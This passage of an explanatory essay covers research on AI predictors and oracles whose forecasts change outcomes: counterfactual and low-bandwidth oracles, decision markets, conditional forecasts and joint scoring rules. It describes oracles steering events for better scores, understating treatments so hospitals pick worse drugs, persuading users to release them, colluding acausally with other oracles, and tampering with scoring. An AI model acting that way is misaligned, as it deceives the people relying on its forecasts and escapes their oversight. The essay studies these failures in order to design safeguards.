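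Other replies made self-knowledge seem less important. Lukas Finnveden argued that if a machine's predictions affect the data its developers later evaluate it on, training will favour any version that happens to give self-fulfilling answers, because those answers come true. He agreed with Maxwell that a machine probably wouldn't behave this way if its developers trained it only on data it couldn't affect and then stopped training it.

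Demski described somebody who keeps asking the machine what he will do and tends to do what it predicts. His behaviour becomes a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and its next predictions make him more regular still. This process arrives at a self-consistent answer even though the machine isn't searching for one.

Maxwell accepted much of this in a follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness*. Operators might ask the machine the same question repeatedly, and each time its data would include its previous answer and people's likely response. The answers could keep changing until they settled on one. Two machines with no self-knowledge could do this together if each learned what the other had predicted.

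He also described a machine that merely assumes that some other, very reliable predictor exists. It drafts its forecast like a story, revising any part that seems implausible. A story in which the reliable predictor is wrong seems implausible, so the machine changes that predictor's forecast. The people in the story then respond differently, and the machine has to revise again. It is likely to stop when the forecast inside the story comes true. Maxwell later conceded that this might not always happen, since fixing one part of the story could make another implausible.

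The petrol example supports the replies to Maxwell. Refitting a single number to the latest records leads to the self-consistent answer of 40%, even though the predictor has no concept of itself. But this retraining doesn't select for expected score, which is worse at 40% than at 0%. Reaching 0% took trial and error or selection. Self-knowledge matters more for a predictor trained only on old records, because those records don't show how it will behave once people respond to it.

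### Several rules that fit the same past

Three predictors trained on the petrol town's old records could work in different ways. The first reports what the chance would be if nobody reacted. The second works out how drivers will respond and reports the figure that will still be true once they do. The third also works out how they will respond, but reports whatever figure gives the best expected score. On the old records all three announce 20%, because no forecast could affect those months, so they have the same training loss, and testing them on other months from those records wouldn't tell them apart. After release, the first announces 20%, the second 40% and the third 0%.

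Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, two of the researchers behind the bank example, see some reason to expect training to produce a predictor that reports its estimates honestly. Any good predictor has to estimate the probabilities, but one that maximised its score would also have to calculate which answer to announce. That extra calculation gains nothing on the training data, so a preference for simple models should count against it. Hubinger's argument also relies on simplicity but addresses a different question, since a predictor could have a detailed model of itself and still report its estimates honestly.

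Training on old records also doesn't determine whether a predictor treats each forecast separately or learns to keep its total error low over every question it will ever face. The second kind could give a poor answer today if that led people to ask fewer or easier questions tomorrow. Hudson and Treutlein think it plausible that many training procedures produce predictors that treat each forecast separately, but they aren't certain, and they know of no way to make it more likely. They consider it unlikely that a predictor would, by default, ignore every kind of effect its answers have.

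A predictor could also have the goal of its past forecasts turning out right. If it later had a chance to influence an event it had forecast, it might act to make the forecast come true. A predictor that only answers questions could do this only through its later answers.

### Where language models fit

Training a large language model usually combines several of these procedures. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of existing text. Because this text is fixed, this stage doesn't reward the model for changing the world the text describes.

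However, the record is fixed only for one model at a time. Later models learn from newer text, including text written by earlier models and reports of what people did in response. If a model's widely read forecast made a bank run more likely, news of the run could end up in the next model's training data. This is retraining on the predictor's own results, as in the petrol town, but it is far messier because forecasts make up a tiny part of the text and each event happens only once. It would tend to push later models towards self-consistent answers rather than the best-scoring ones.

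A model trained on many accounts of AI forecasts coming true may treat AI as the reliable predictor in Maxwell's argument. When it writes about a future in which people consult an AI, it may then favour stories in which the AI turns out to be right.

Many developers go on to train their models by reinforcement learning. If they reinforce a model's written forecasts according to their scores, the model learns by trial and error. This training can't reward the model for influencing outcomes if the events are already over or nobody acts on the forecasts. But if people act on the forecasts before the outcomes are known, the model's scores will reflect its influence as well as its accuracy. The same is true if a company compares several versions of a model, each with its own customers, and keeps the one whose live forecasts scored best.

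These conclusions follow from how the procedures work, not from observing language models. Krueger and colleagues experimented on much smaller learners, and Oesterheld and colleagues' theorems describe idealised ones. A direct test could use reinforcement learning to train a language model to make forecasts for two simulated petrol towns, then compare it with a copy whose forecasts the simulated drivers never saw. The truthful answer is 40% in the town used here and 60% in the more nervous town from earlier, where every real chance is 10 points higher. A model that had learned to steer the outcome would announce less than 40% in the first town and more than 60% in the second. If the model were merely bad at predicting drivers, we would have no particular reason to expect its errors to go in opposite directions.

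## Can a predictor be asked what would happen if nobody read its answer?

An answer that nobody reads can't change events, so an oracle scored only on such answers would gain nothing by trying to steer events. But it would be useless if people could never read any of its answers. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed hiding a few answers at random, scoring only those, and letting people read the rest. They called this design a counterfactual oracle because its answers describe what would happen if nobody saw them.

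They made pessimistic assumptions. Their oracle may be arbitrarily intelligent, and at least one thing it could write would lead its users to release it, which would bring it the highest possible reward. An ordinary reward-maximising oracle would write exactly that. A counterfactual oracle handles each question as follows:

1. Users ask a precise question, such as how likely the town is to run out of petrol next month. The oracle stores its answer where nobody can see it.
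2. A random draw decides whether to hide the answer.
3. If the draw hides the answer, nobody ever reads it. A simple program waits to see what happens and scores the oracle.
4. If the draw doesn't hide it, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do the users read the answer.

The reward is

R = I × S(F, o),

where o is the answer, F is what happens, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 if the answer is hidden and 0 if it is shown. If the draw hides a fraction h of answers, the expected reward for answering o is

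h × E[S(F, o) given that the answer is hidden] + (1 − h) × 0.

The second term is zero whatever the answer says, even if it starts a panic or persuades somebody to release the oracle. In the first term, the answer affects the score but not the event, because nobody has read it. Forecasting petrol shortages is then like forecasting rain, and honesty is the best policy again. If the chance of a shortage is 20% when nobody publishes a forecast, the expected Brier loss is

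h × [(o − 0.2)² + 0.16].

This is smallest when the oracle answers 20%, no matter how rarely the draw hides an answer. An ordinary predictor that maximised its score would answer 0%.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) explains the design with a causal diagram. An oracle can gain by steering events only if its answer affects the world and the state of the world affects its reward. Hiding the answer cuts the link from the answer to the world, and showing it cuts the links to the reward. The oracle must also be unable to influence the random draw that decides whether its answer is shown. Under the Brier score, it receives no penalty for a shown answer and usually some penalty for a hidden one, so an oracle that could influence the draw would gain by having every answer shown.

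The 20% forecast is correct if no drivers read it, but once they do, the real chance rises to 30%. Armstrong and O'Rourke found the same kind of error when they trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If a forecast was public, the company's profit was 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from hidden forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on public ones. A company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 when a forecast of 6 was public. The self-consistent forecast for that company, meaning the one that would still be correct once public, was 10.5.

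### The cost of hiding answers

If the draw hides 1 answer in 100, the developers need about 5,000 questions to get 50 scored outcomes on average, and about 6,200 to be 95% sure of getting 50. A single town with monthly forecasts would take more than 400 years to supply 5,000 questions, while 100 towns would take just over four. Even with 50 outcomes, if the real chance of a shortage is 20%, the share of shortages among them could easily be anywhere from 9% to 31%.

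Hiding 1 answer in 10 would cut the number of questions needed to about 500, but users would go without a tenth of the forecasts. Either way, getting 50 scored outcomes requires hiding 50 answers, and some of those may be warnings that people needed. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that people must also do what is needed to settle the question when the answer is hidden. For example, an oracle can usefully forecast whether a treatment will work only if doctors test the treatment when the forecast is hidden.

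Hiding the answer in randomly chosen months can distinguish the petrol town's three predictors, which gave different answers after release but which old records couldn't tell apart. The drawback is that people go without an answer in those months, which using old records would avoid. In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Paul Christiano stresses that the decision to use a case for training comes after the system has answered. If the system can't predict that decision, it can't behave well only when it is being scored. In hidden months, a predictor that always announces 40% or always announces 0% has an expected loss of 0.20, compared with 0.16 for one that announces 20%. Training on those months therefore favours the predictor that reports what would happen if nobody read its answer.

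Random hiding also keeps the training data up to date. Christiano expects that less burdensome precautions would be enough in most cases, and treats the random draw as a demonstration that a robust solution exists and isn't too burdensome.

### Asking the predictor to imagine silence

The design doesn't need a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, shows that a system that simply continues a record of events would do. The record lists past predictions and observations, with a special symbol marking each occasion when the answer was hidden. To ask about next month, the developers add the symbol to the end of the record and have the system predict what comes next. This works if, once the symbol is there, the chance of each outcome is the same whatever the system predicts:

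P(outcome | history, hidden, p) = P(outcome | history, hidden, p′) for any predictions p and p′.

Armstrong adds that comparing the forecasts with and without the symbol shows how much an answer could influence events. In the petrol town, the forecast would be 20% with the symbol and 40% without it. Users who saw a gap that large would have reason not to take the 20% at face value.

Koen Holtman's *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes hiding answers only inside the oracle's model of the world, where people always see a blank screen. Real users then get every answer, but the oracle has no real blank screens to learn from. Holtman suggests it learn from times when people received an answer to an unrelated question. For example, a month in which the oracle forecast only rainfall shows how drivers behave without a petrol forecast.

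Bengio and colleagues likewise suggest asking their predictor for the probability of an event on the assumption that its answer is deleted at once. They warn that this fails if the assumption contradicts the training data. A conditional probability is the chance that the event happens and the assumption holds, divided by the chance that the assumption holds. If the predictor is certain that people always read its answers, this means dividing zero by zero, and any answer would be equally acceptable. Occasionally deleting a real answer would avoid this problem. Bengio and colleagues also propose running a second copy of the predictor to judge whether revealing the answer would cause harm, without changing the answer itself.

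### Choosing from a short list

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design, the low-bandwidth oracle, lets people read every answer but restricts the oracle to a short list that its designers believe is safe. An oracle that can say only "yes" or "no" is very unlikely to talk its way out of confinement. If the question is which of n companies' shares will do best next week, the list is the companies' names, and the reward could be

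(n − r) ÷ (n − 1),

where r is the rank of the company the oracle chose. It earns 1 for naming the best performer and 0 for naming the worst.

The list limits the damage an oracle can do, but the oracle still has an incentive to influence events because its reward depends on what happens after people read its answer. Even a one-word answer could start a bank run. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing the best answer doesn't change which answer is best. The worst questions are those where the oracle can make an unlikely outcome likely by naming it.

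Some useful questions have no obvious way to score the answer. If people ask which research project to fund and then fund only that one, they have nothing to compare it with. Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest also funding a project chosen at random and rewarding the oracle for how much better its choice does than the random one.

Dividing a long answer among several oracles can bring the danger back. Suppose the designers trust any message of up to 5 bits, which allows 32 answers, but their question has 1,024 possible answers. Two oracles could each supply half of the 10 bits needed. However, the designers have checked only the halves, and some combinations might be dangerous. If the designers can score only the complete answer, both oracles could gain by completing a message that gets them released. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider the split safe only if the designers can check and reward one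 half before asking for the other. A single oracle that cared about its total reward over many questions could cause the same problem by spreading a dangerous message over several answers.

### When another oracle is still speaking

The argument for a counterfactual oracle assumes that hiding its answer leaves people without a forecast. Suppose instead that two companies publish forecasts for the petrol town, each independently hides a random 1 in 100, and drivers respond to the average of the forecasts they can see. When one company's forecast is hidden, drivers almost always still see the other's. Each oracle therefore learns how often petrol runs out when drivers have seen its rival's forecast. Retraining each oracle on the months when its forecast was hidden would raise both forecasts to about 39.6%, close to the self-consistent answer of 40%, even though neither oracle is trained to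 influence the outcome. With the bank's reaction curve, two such oracles could settle near either 10% or 87%.

A single draw that hides all the forecasts at once would bring the petrol forecasts back to 20%. One company could arrange this for its own oracles, but rival companies would have to coordinate. Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn users not to ask a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is hidden. If the first oracle predicts that they will, its forecast will describe a world in which they have read the second oracle's answer.

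More capable oracles might cooperate without communicating. In *Hyperrationality and acausal trade break oracles*, Armstrong argues that both of his designs fail if each oracle reasons that similar systems will make the same choice as it does. In the petrol town, if both oracles announce about 39.6%, each has an expected loss of about 0.24 when it is scored. If both announce 0%, each benefits from the calm that the other creates, and the loss falls to 0.20. Either could cut its own loss to 0.16 by switching to 20%, so their cooperation would fail if each took the other's forecast as given, but would hold if each treated its own choice as determining the other's. A shared draw removes the benefit of cooperating, because neither forecast is public in the months when the oracles are scored.

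Hiding an answer can also alert people. Drivers used to a monthly forecast might take a missing one as bad news and fill their tanks. If this raised the town's chance of a shortage to 35%, the oracle would learn to forecast 35%, although the chance would be 20% if nobody had expected a forecast. The oracle would still have no incentive to steer the outcome, because the content of a hidden answer has no effect. But its forecast would describe a town alarmed by the missing forecast, which isn't what the users meant to ask about. Holtman's suggestion of learning from answers to unrelated questions would help, since nobody noticed anything missing on those occasions.

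### Whose scores, and which goal?

In *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, Dai (2019) accepts that the design solves some problems but objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke calling it safe. Dai worries, among other things, that a capable predictor may reason about where its scores come from. It might conclude that it is probably in a simulation whose operators, human or alien, will at some point replace the real outcomes with ones they have chosen. The answer that scores best would then be whatever they were going to supply. If the predictor couldn't tell a simulated Earth from the real one, it would give that answer on both, possibly with disastrous effects on the real one.

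Dai also describes a version without simulations, in which the predictor forecasts that a hostile government or AI will take control of its training data. Random hiding doesn't help in either case, because whoever controls the data also controls the outcomes used to score hidden answers. Scoring answers quickly would leave less time for a takeover, but it wouldn't rule out a simulation. No experiment shows how likely any of this is. A small network that forecasts petrol shortages couldn't reason this way, so the worry applies to much more capable systems with a broad understanding of the world.

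Training may also produce a system with a different goal from the one its developers intended. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, replied to Dai that a physical machine calculates the score, so a capable oracle might tamper with it. Christiano answered that gradient descent doesn't train a system to tamper, and that the danger is a system that acquires its own goal during training. Dai then realised that even an oracle whose only goal was to reduce the true gap between its answer and the outcome might break out and change the outcome. Developers would need an oracle that reduces its error while behaving as if it couldn't influence events, even if it had found a way to. Dai called this "a rather unnatural kind of agent". Developers can't use hidden answers to tell this agent from an oracle that would change the outcome if it could, as long as neither has had the chance.

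An oracle might also try to improve its score on later questions. It could announce 0% in January to keep drivers calm into February, when its answer might be hidden and scored. Hubinger thought that training might produce such systems even without rewarding this behaviour, because they may be simpler or more natural than systems that optimize only their current score. Dai replied that a worse answer now means a higher loss now, so gradient descent should push the system back towards optimizing only its current score. That argument doesn't cover selection among many predictors. Such selection taught Krueger and colleagues' learners to give up score in one round for a gain in the next. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* treats predicting a world without the answer and optimizing only the current score as separate properties, so developers would have to check for both.

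Randomly hiding answers is more likely to catch an oracle that gives false answers repeatedly than one that does so once. If an oracle gives 100 false answers and each has a 1% chance of being hidden, there is a 63% chance that at least one is hidden and scored. If it gives only one false answer, on a decisive occasion, there is a 99% chance that people will read it and that training will never correct it.

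*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes a test that researchers can run at any time. They tell a model that they will try to do whatever it predicts, then ask what experiment they will run next and what the result will be. They then ask again, but tell the model that they will ignore its answer. If the model favours simple experiments only when it expects people to follow its prediction, it may be choosing answers that are easy to make true. A model that does this could still pass if it recognised the test.

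### Answers about the wrong world

Heitzig makes an objection that would apply even to a perfectly trained counterfactual oracle. Someone who has read the answer is not in the world where nobody read it, and they knew this would be so when they asked. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the answer describes the wrong world. Armstrong had acknowledged the problem in 2019 in *Contest*, a post offering $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, where he wrote that the answer might be about "another world, that we don't inhabit". Heitzig would instead have the oracle account for readers' reactions and report a set of probabilities rather than a single one.

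This can make an answer about whether a bank will fail of little use. In the earlier example, the chance of a run rose from 5% to 8.5% once depositors had read the forecast, so runs would be 70% more common than the forecast implied. A depositor who knows that the 5% applies only if nobody reads the forecast must still work out how everyone else will react to it, which is the hard part of her question.

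A warning can be useful even if what it predicts never happens. In the epidemic example, the oracle would forecast an outbreak, and policy makers would respond with social distancing. The forecast would turn out wrong, but they would have learned from it what they needed to prevent. Holtman notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks generally want to use its predictions to keep them from coming true. The policy makers still need some other reason to believe that distancing works, since the forecast only covers what happens without it.

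For other questions, it hardly matters that the answer describes a world where nobody read it. Suppose an oracle predicts the proof that a mathematician would have published next year if she hadn't seen its answer. Once she reads it, she will spend the year on something else, so the prediction is no longer true of her. But unlike the depositor, she doesn't need an accurate forecast of her own world, because the proof is as valid as before and other mathematicians can check it regardless of where it came from.

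Dai's entry in Armstrong's contest proposed using this idea to speed up AI safety research. The oracle would predict the most highly rated posts on a research forum over some future period. If the draw hid the prediction, researchers would write their posts as usual, and a program would score the oracle on how closely its text resembled theirs. Otherwise, researchers could read the predicted posts straight away. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for the counterfactual oracle were like this one, using it to automate or speed up difficult human work.

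If the draw hid 1 answer in 100, people would do the work themselves only once for every 99 times they received it early. This assumes that the oracle can predict the work, which for a new proof means being able to find it. It also depends on the program that measures resemblance, which may give a proof with one fatal error almost as high a score as a correct one because the two look so similar. Dai added that if the program were itself a machine learning model, the oracle might write text that exploited the model's weaknesses, and that a simpler measure might be necessary.

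Long written answers carry a further risk. Another entrant proposed that users who saw no answer should wait a week and then write the most useful message they could to their past selves, which the oracle would have to predict. The entrant also pointed out that if a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message, and an accurate oracle would show its text to people in the present. If people kept using oracles during that week, even an AI that took over years later might get a message to the present, because each oracle could pass on a message from the next.

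A reply in the same discussion suggested breaking the chain by having people stop using oracles for N days whenever the draw hides an answer that looks N days ahead. The oracle predicts what happens after its answer is hidden, so the world it describes would contain no messages from later oracles. A hostile AI that arose within the N days could still write the message. Looking only a week ahead would leave less time for that, but each answer could then save at most a week of research.

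## Can a predictor be asked about each possible action separately?

A counterfactual oracle could warn policy makers that an outbreak is coming, but it couldn't tell them whether social distancing would stop it. They could instead ask for the chance of an outbreak if they impose distancing and the chance if they don't. In the earlier example, where no single public number could be right, the answers are 0% with distancing and 100% without it. Both are still true after the policy makers read them and impose distancing.

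A conditional forecast gives a separate prediction for each action that people could take in response. Boeken and colleagues point to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which forecasts global temperatures separately for several scenarios of future air pollution. If a government cuts pollution because of the forecast for the worst scenario, that doesn't make the forecast wrong.

In an example from *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025), an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. If the model predicts 90%, these patients get extra care and only 20% die. If the hospital then retrains the model to predict 20%, they lose the extra care and 90% die. A predictor that picked the answer with the best expected score would announce 70%, the highest prediction that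 doesn't trigger extra care, and 90% of them would die. A conditional forecast of 90% without extra care and 20% with it is right whatever the hospital does.

### When the forecast changes more than the decision

Boeken and colleagues prove that a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist if and only if the forecast can affect the outcome only through the action.

One half of this is easy to see, because once the policy makers have decided on distancing, the forecast has no further influence and the chance of an outbreak is a fixed number that the forecaster can report. However abruptly they react to the forecast, their reaction changes only which action they take, not what follows from it. The proof of the other half assumes that the forecast can also affect the outcome by a second route, other than through the action, and constructs a reaction along that route that makes every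 answer wrong.

Morale could be such a route. Suppose a manager asks how likely a project is to finish on time if she goes ahead with it, and her staff read the answer. If it is above 50%, they relax and finish late. If it is 50% or less, they work weekends and finish on time. No answer is right, even though the question is about a single action. If the staff's effort changed more gradually with the answer, a right answer could exist, but a predictor rewarded by the Brier score could again improve its score by steering them, as it did with the drivers in the petrol town.

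The manager could ask for the chance of success with and without weekend work. That removes the second route, but she can't directly choose how hard people work, so she would still have to guess which answer applied.

An action can also be described too vaguely. In Hudson's example, a professor asks how much they would enjoy each of several restaurants, but not each dish. A forecast that they won't enjoy a restaurant might lead them to order something cheap there, which could affect how good the meal is. Asking about every dish would fix this, but it would take many more questions.

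Conditional forecasts suit a single decision maker better than a crowd. A bank run, for example, consists of thousands of depositors' decisions. A predictor could correctly state the chance of a run if most depositors withdraw their money, but depositors can already work that out themselves.

The questions must also be about what an action would cause. Suppose officials usually impose distancing only after hospitals report a surge in cases. Outbreaks may then be more common after distancing than without it, and a model that copied this pattern would advise against distancing. For their main results, Boeken and colleagues assume that nothing influences both the action and the outcome. They extend these results to cases where something does, such as the hospital reports, provided that the forecaster can see it and take it into account.

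### A lie that nobody can check

Even when a correct answer exists, a forecaster may not gain by giving it. Boeken and colleagues show this with an example adapted from Othman and Sandholm (2010). In a hospital version, drug A cures 50% of patients and drug B cures 25%. The hospital asks for a forecast for each drug, uses the drug with the higher forecast, and scores the forecaster on what happens to the patients.

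| Forecast for drug A | Forecast for drug B | Drug used | Patients cured | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | 0.25 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 60% | B | 25% | 0.31 |

The forecaster gets a better score by understating how well drug A works, because drug B's results are more predictable and the Brier score rewards predictability. The hospital then chooses drug B and loses half the cures. It cannot notice the error, because it never uses drug A and the forecast for drug B is exactly right. Exaggerating how well drug B works would also get it chosen, but the hospital would then see drug B's actual results, and the forecaster's score would be worse.

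The same thing can happen in the intensive care unit. If an honest predictor reports that 20% of patients will die with extra care, the hospital provides it, and the predictor's expected loss is 0.16. If the predictor instead reports that 95% will die with extra care and 90% without it, the hospital has no reason to provide it. The predictor's expected loss falls to 0.09, and 70 more patients in every 100 die.

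Othman and Sandholm proved that the Brier score shares this problem with every other symmetric score. With a single predictor, none of them can both encourage honesty and let the user always take the best action. A symmetric score treats all outcomes alike, so it doesn't give a larger reward for a cure than for a death. Hudson wants to keep this property because the designer then doesn't have to specify how good every possible outcome is, which is a notoriously hard part of making AI safe.

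### Betting on decisions

Economists ran into the problem in decision markets, which Robin Hanson proposed as a way to choose between policies. Traders bet on what would happen under each policy, the decision maker adopts the one with the best forecast, and the bets on the others are void. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* points out that traders can therefore distort the forecast for a policy without losing money if the decision maker doesn't adopt it.

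In *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, Chen, Kash and colleagues describe a manager who wants to hire whichever of two developers is more likely to finish a project on time. The market gives developer A a 60% chance and developer B an 80% chance. An expert agrees about B but thinks A's chance is 70%. The market pays for improving its forecasts, so she would earn money for correcting A's figure, but only if the manager hires A. If she reports both estimates honestly, the manager hires B and she earns nothing. If she pushes the forecast for B below 70%, the manager hires A and she is paid for the correction.

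Here the expert wants the manager to choose the developer she knows more about than the market does, whether or not that developer is the more predictable one.

### Lies about the action that people take

In these examples the forecast for the chosen action is true, but that isn't guaranteed. Suppose drug A is the hospital's usual treatment, and the hospital switches to drug B only if the forecast is at most 40% for A and at least 40% for B. An honest forecaster keeps the hospital on drug A and has an expected loss of 0.25. A forecaster who announces 40% for both drugs makes the hospital switch to drug B, which actually cures 25% of patients, and has a lower expected loss of 0.21.

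It doesn't help much either if the hospital sometimes experiments. If it picks a drug at random for a third of its patients and follows its usual rule for the rest, the honest forecaster still has a higher expected loss (0.24) than the dishonest one (0.22).

Boeken and colleagues prove an impossibility theorem for any score, such as the Brier score, under which a slightly wrong forecast of something predictable can beat a perfect forecast of something unpredictable. For every such score, users could respond to forecasts in a way that makes a false answer score better than a true one, where the false answer is about an action they might actually take. This holds even if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action, and even if users always give every action some chance of being chosen.

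The theorem limits what a score can guarantee when the designer doesn't know how users will decide. It doesn't mean that lying improves the predictor's score with every user. The designer can also avoid this limit by using information the theorem doesn't allow, such as the probability of each action, the user's own goals, or the results of repeated cases.

### Trying every action sometimes

Chen and colleagues require the decision maker to give every action some chance, and they divide the score by that chance. Suppose the hospital gives the drug with the better forecast to 95% of patients, chosen at random, and the other drug to the remaining 5%. Losses on the favoured drug are divided by 0.95 and losses on the other by 0.05. The forecaster's expected loss is then

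0.95 × (loss on favoured drug ÷ 0.95) + 0.05 × (loss on other drug ÷ 0.05),

which is just the loss on one drug plus the loss on the other. It no longer matters which drug the hospital favours. Honesty gives an expected loss of 0.25 + 0.19 = 0.44, and understating drug A as 20% raises it to 0.53. Without the division, the same lie would still pay, because the hospital would rarely test it.

Chen and colleagues prove that no payment rule can make honesty strictly best for every action unless every action has some chance of being taken. If the hospital will never use a drug, a forecaster who thinks it cures 10% of patients and one who thinks it cures 90% expect the same pay for any given report, so no payment rule can give both of them a reason to tell the truth.

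However, some patients would get the worse drug. With a 5% chance, 50 in every 1,000 would get it, and 12 or 13 fewer would be cured. The hospital could lower the chance, but it has to divide the score by that chance when the unlikely drug is used, so the largest possible payment grows without limit as the chance approaches zero. If a forecaster could earn up to $1,000 on a drug before the division and the budget is $20,000, the chance can't be less than 5%. Hudson adds that an AI would need more training data as the chances became smaller, and that people may not know exactly how likely they are to take each action.

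People may also refuse to take an action once they have read an unfavorable prediction about it. In Chen and colleagues' example, a manager would have to be willing to hire the slower developer after reading that he was slower, which they concede is "simply not credible behavior". Being willing to take an action that might be catastrophic is even less credible.

*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes avoiding random choices by having experts forecast something related to each action's consequences that people can observe whichever action they choose. A hospital might ask how each of two drugs will perform on tissue samples in a laboratory, test both, and then give all its patients the better one. The forecaster's score doesn't depend on the decision, but the forecasts are useful only to the extent that laboratory results predict what happens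 in patients.

### Paying for the user's benefit

The hospital could instead pay the forecaster according to how well its patients do, for example 1 for each cure and 0 otherwise. She and the hospital would then both want to use drug A. But she would have no reason to be more accurate than it takes to get the hospital to choose the right drug. Forecasts of 99% for drug A and 1% for drug B would earn her just as much as the true figures.

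Boeken and colleagues solve this by adding a small bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is 0.2 × (1 − Brier loss), an honest forecaster expects 0.5 for the cures and 0.15 for accuracy, a total of 0.65. Announcing 99% for drug A would reduce the total to 0.60, and getting drug B chosen would reduce it to 0.41, so the forecaster now does best by being honest about the chosen drug.

The bonus must be small enough that the forecaster never favors a more predictable action over a better one. Boeken and colleagues' guarantee requires the largest possible bonus to be less than the smallest difference in expected benefit between any two actions, which is 0.25 here. The user must therefore know roughly how large that difference is without knowing which action is better. If one drug cured 50% of patients and the other 49%, the largest possible bonus would have to be below 0.01, and an error of 10 percentage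 points would reduce the forecaster's bonus by less than 0.0001. The forecaster also has no reason to be accurate about the rejected drug, as long as it predicts a lower cure rate for that drug than for the other.

Everything that matters about a new technology or a law is much harder to measure than the number of patients a hospital cures. Hudson also warns that some outcomes could change what the user values, or their ability to report it. For an AI, this repair gives up much of the point of building a predictor, because the system would have an incentive to bring about certain outcomes. If the measure of benefit left something out, the system would have an incentive to steer people towards the wrong ones.

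### Removing the reward for predictability

Boeken and colleagues' other repair extends the method from earlier in which the scorer uses repeated outcomes to work out how unpredictable they were. For each action, the scorer compares the forecast with the results of at least two cases in which people took it. If n patients receive a drug and a fraction c of them are cured, a forecast of p gets a loss of

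(c − p)² − c(1 − c) ÷ (n − 1).

Suppose the forecast for drug A is 50% and 6 of 10 patients are cured. The first part is 0.01 and the second is about 0.027, so the loss is −0.017. A single loss can be negative by chance, but the average over many groups of patients is exactly the squared gap between the forecast and the real cure rate. Boeken and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with 2 to 46 cases. Simpler estimates, including one for the reweighted score with estimated probabilities, were biased in small samples.

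This removes the reward for misleading the hospital that switches drugs only at 40%. Announcing 40% for both drugs now has an expected loss of 0.0225, and honesty has none. But a forecaster who tells the original lie, understating drug A as 20% and correctly giving 25% for drug B, also has an expected loss of zero. She no longer gains by lying, but she isn't penalized for it, because the hospital never uses drug A. To make honesty strictly better, the hospital would have to use both drugs at least occasionally.

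The three repairs are for forecasters who compare what different answers would earn. A predictor that learns separately from the records of each action doesn't make that comparison. Boeken and colleagues prove that fitting such a model to a single round of records makes it correct, and retraining then leaves it unchanged, if the forecast affects the outcome only through the action and every action has some chance of being taken. This assumes that the round contains enough records and that the model is flexible enough to represent the truth. The predictor of petrol shortages, by contrast, needed several rounds of retraining to get close to its self-consistent answer.

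### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's proposal keeps a symmetric score and doesn't require random choices. The user asks two or more predictors the same questions and rewards each one with its own score minus the average score of the others.

Suppose two predictors announce r₁ and r₂ for the chosen drug, and its real cure rate is q. With the Brier score, the first predictor receives its rival's loss minus its own:

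[(r₂ − q)² + q(1 − q)] − [(r₁ − q)² + q(1 − q)] = (r₂ − q)² − (r₁ − q)².

The term q(1 − q), which rewarded predictable outcomes, cancels. Choosing a drug whose effects are easier to predict raises both predictors' scores equally, so neither gains an advantage. In the discussion of *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a reader asked whether the predictors might try to make the world less predictable. That would lower all their scores equally, so it would also cancel.

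The user also needs a rule for combining the forecasts. In Hudson's main version, the hospital takes the more favourable of the two forecasts for each drug, then uses the drug that looks best. Under this rule, a shared understatement isn't stable, because either predictor gains by correcting it. Suppose both predictors give 20% for drug A, when the true figure is 50%, and correctly give 25% for drug B. The hospital uses drug B and both receive zero. If one of them switches to 50% for drug A, the hospital uses drug A, and that predictor receives 0.09 because its rival is 30 points wrong.

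Suppose instead that both predictors exaggerate drug B's figure to 60%. If one switches to the true 25%, the hospital still uses drug B because it goes by the other's 60%. The honest predictor then receives about 0.12. Whether the predictors understate the best drug or exaggerate another one, at least one of them can gain by telling the truth.

Hudson proves that if two or more predictors all know the real probabilities, the user takes the best action in every equilibrium, meaning every situation in which no predictor could gain by changing only its own forecasts. All the predictors are honest about that action. They can still be wrong about rejected actions, but not by too much. Suppose drug B cures 40% of patients and one predictor says 5%. Its rival could say 51%, which would get drug B chosen over drug A. The rival would be off by 11 points, but the first predictor would be off by 35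 and would lose.

When predictors disagree, users may want to average their forecasts instead of ignoring the less favourable one. Hudson shows that averaging also works with two predictors if the user's preferences are reasonably consistent, but it can fail with more. Suppose ten predictors all falsely say that drug A cures nobody and drug B cures 25%. If one of them changes its forecasts to 100% for A and 0% for B, the averages become 10% and 22.5%, so the hospital still uses drug B. No predictor can expose the lie by itself, although nine acting together could gain by exposing it. The user can avoid this problem by picking at random which predictor to believe.

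The 2024 version of the paper adds that, with a symmetric score, only payments that sum to zero can achieve this. Hudson concludes that such incentives are very unlikely to arise by accident, so developers have to build them in.

It also describes two ways to choose from a long list of actions. The user can split the list in half, ask which half contains the better option, and repeat with that half, which takes about 10 comparisons for 1,000 actions. Or the user can first ask a separate predictor which action they will end up taking, then have the rivals compare that action with all the others together, which takes only one comparison.

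A user who wants accurate forecasts for several actions must still choose among them with some randomness. Chen and colleagues' method gives every action some chance of being chosen, however bad the action is. But with competing predictors, the user can randomize among only the actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth, so they never have to risk a catastrophic one.

### What Hudson's experiments tested

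Hudson tried the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities of the outcomes. A simulated user had random preferences and was more likely to choose actions whose forecasts better matched them. Hudson deliberately rewarded steering by including the predictors' effect on the user's choice in the training calculation.

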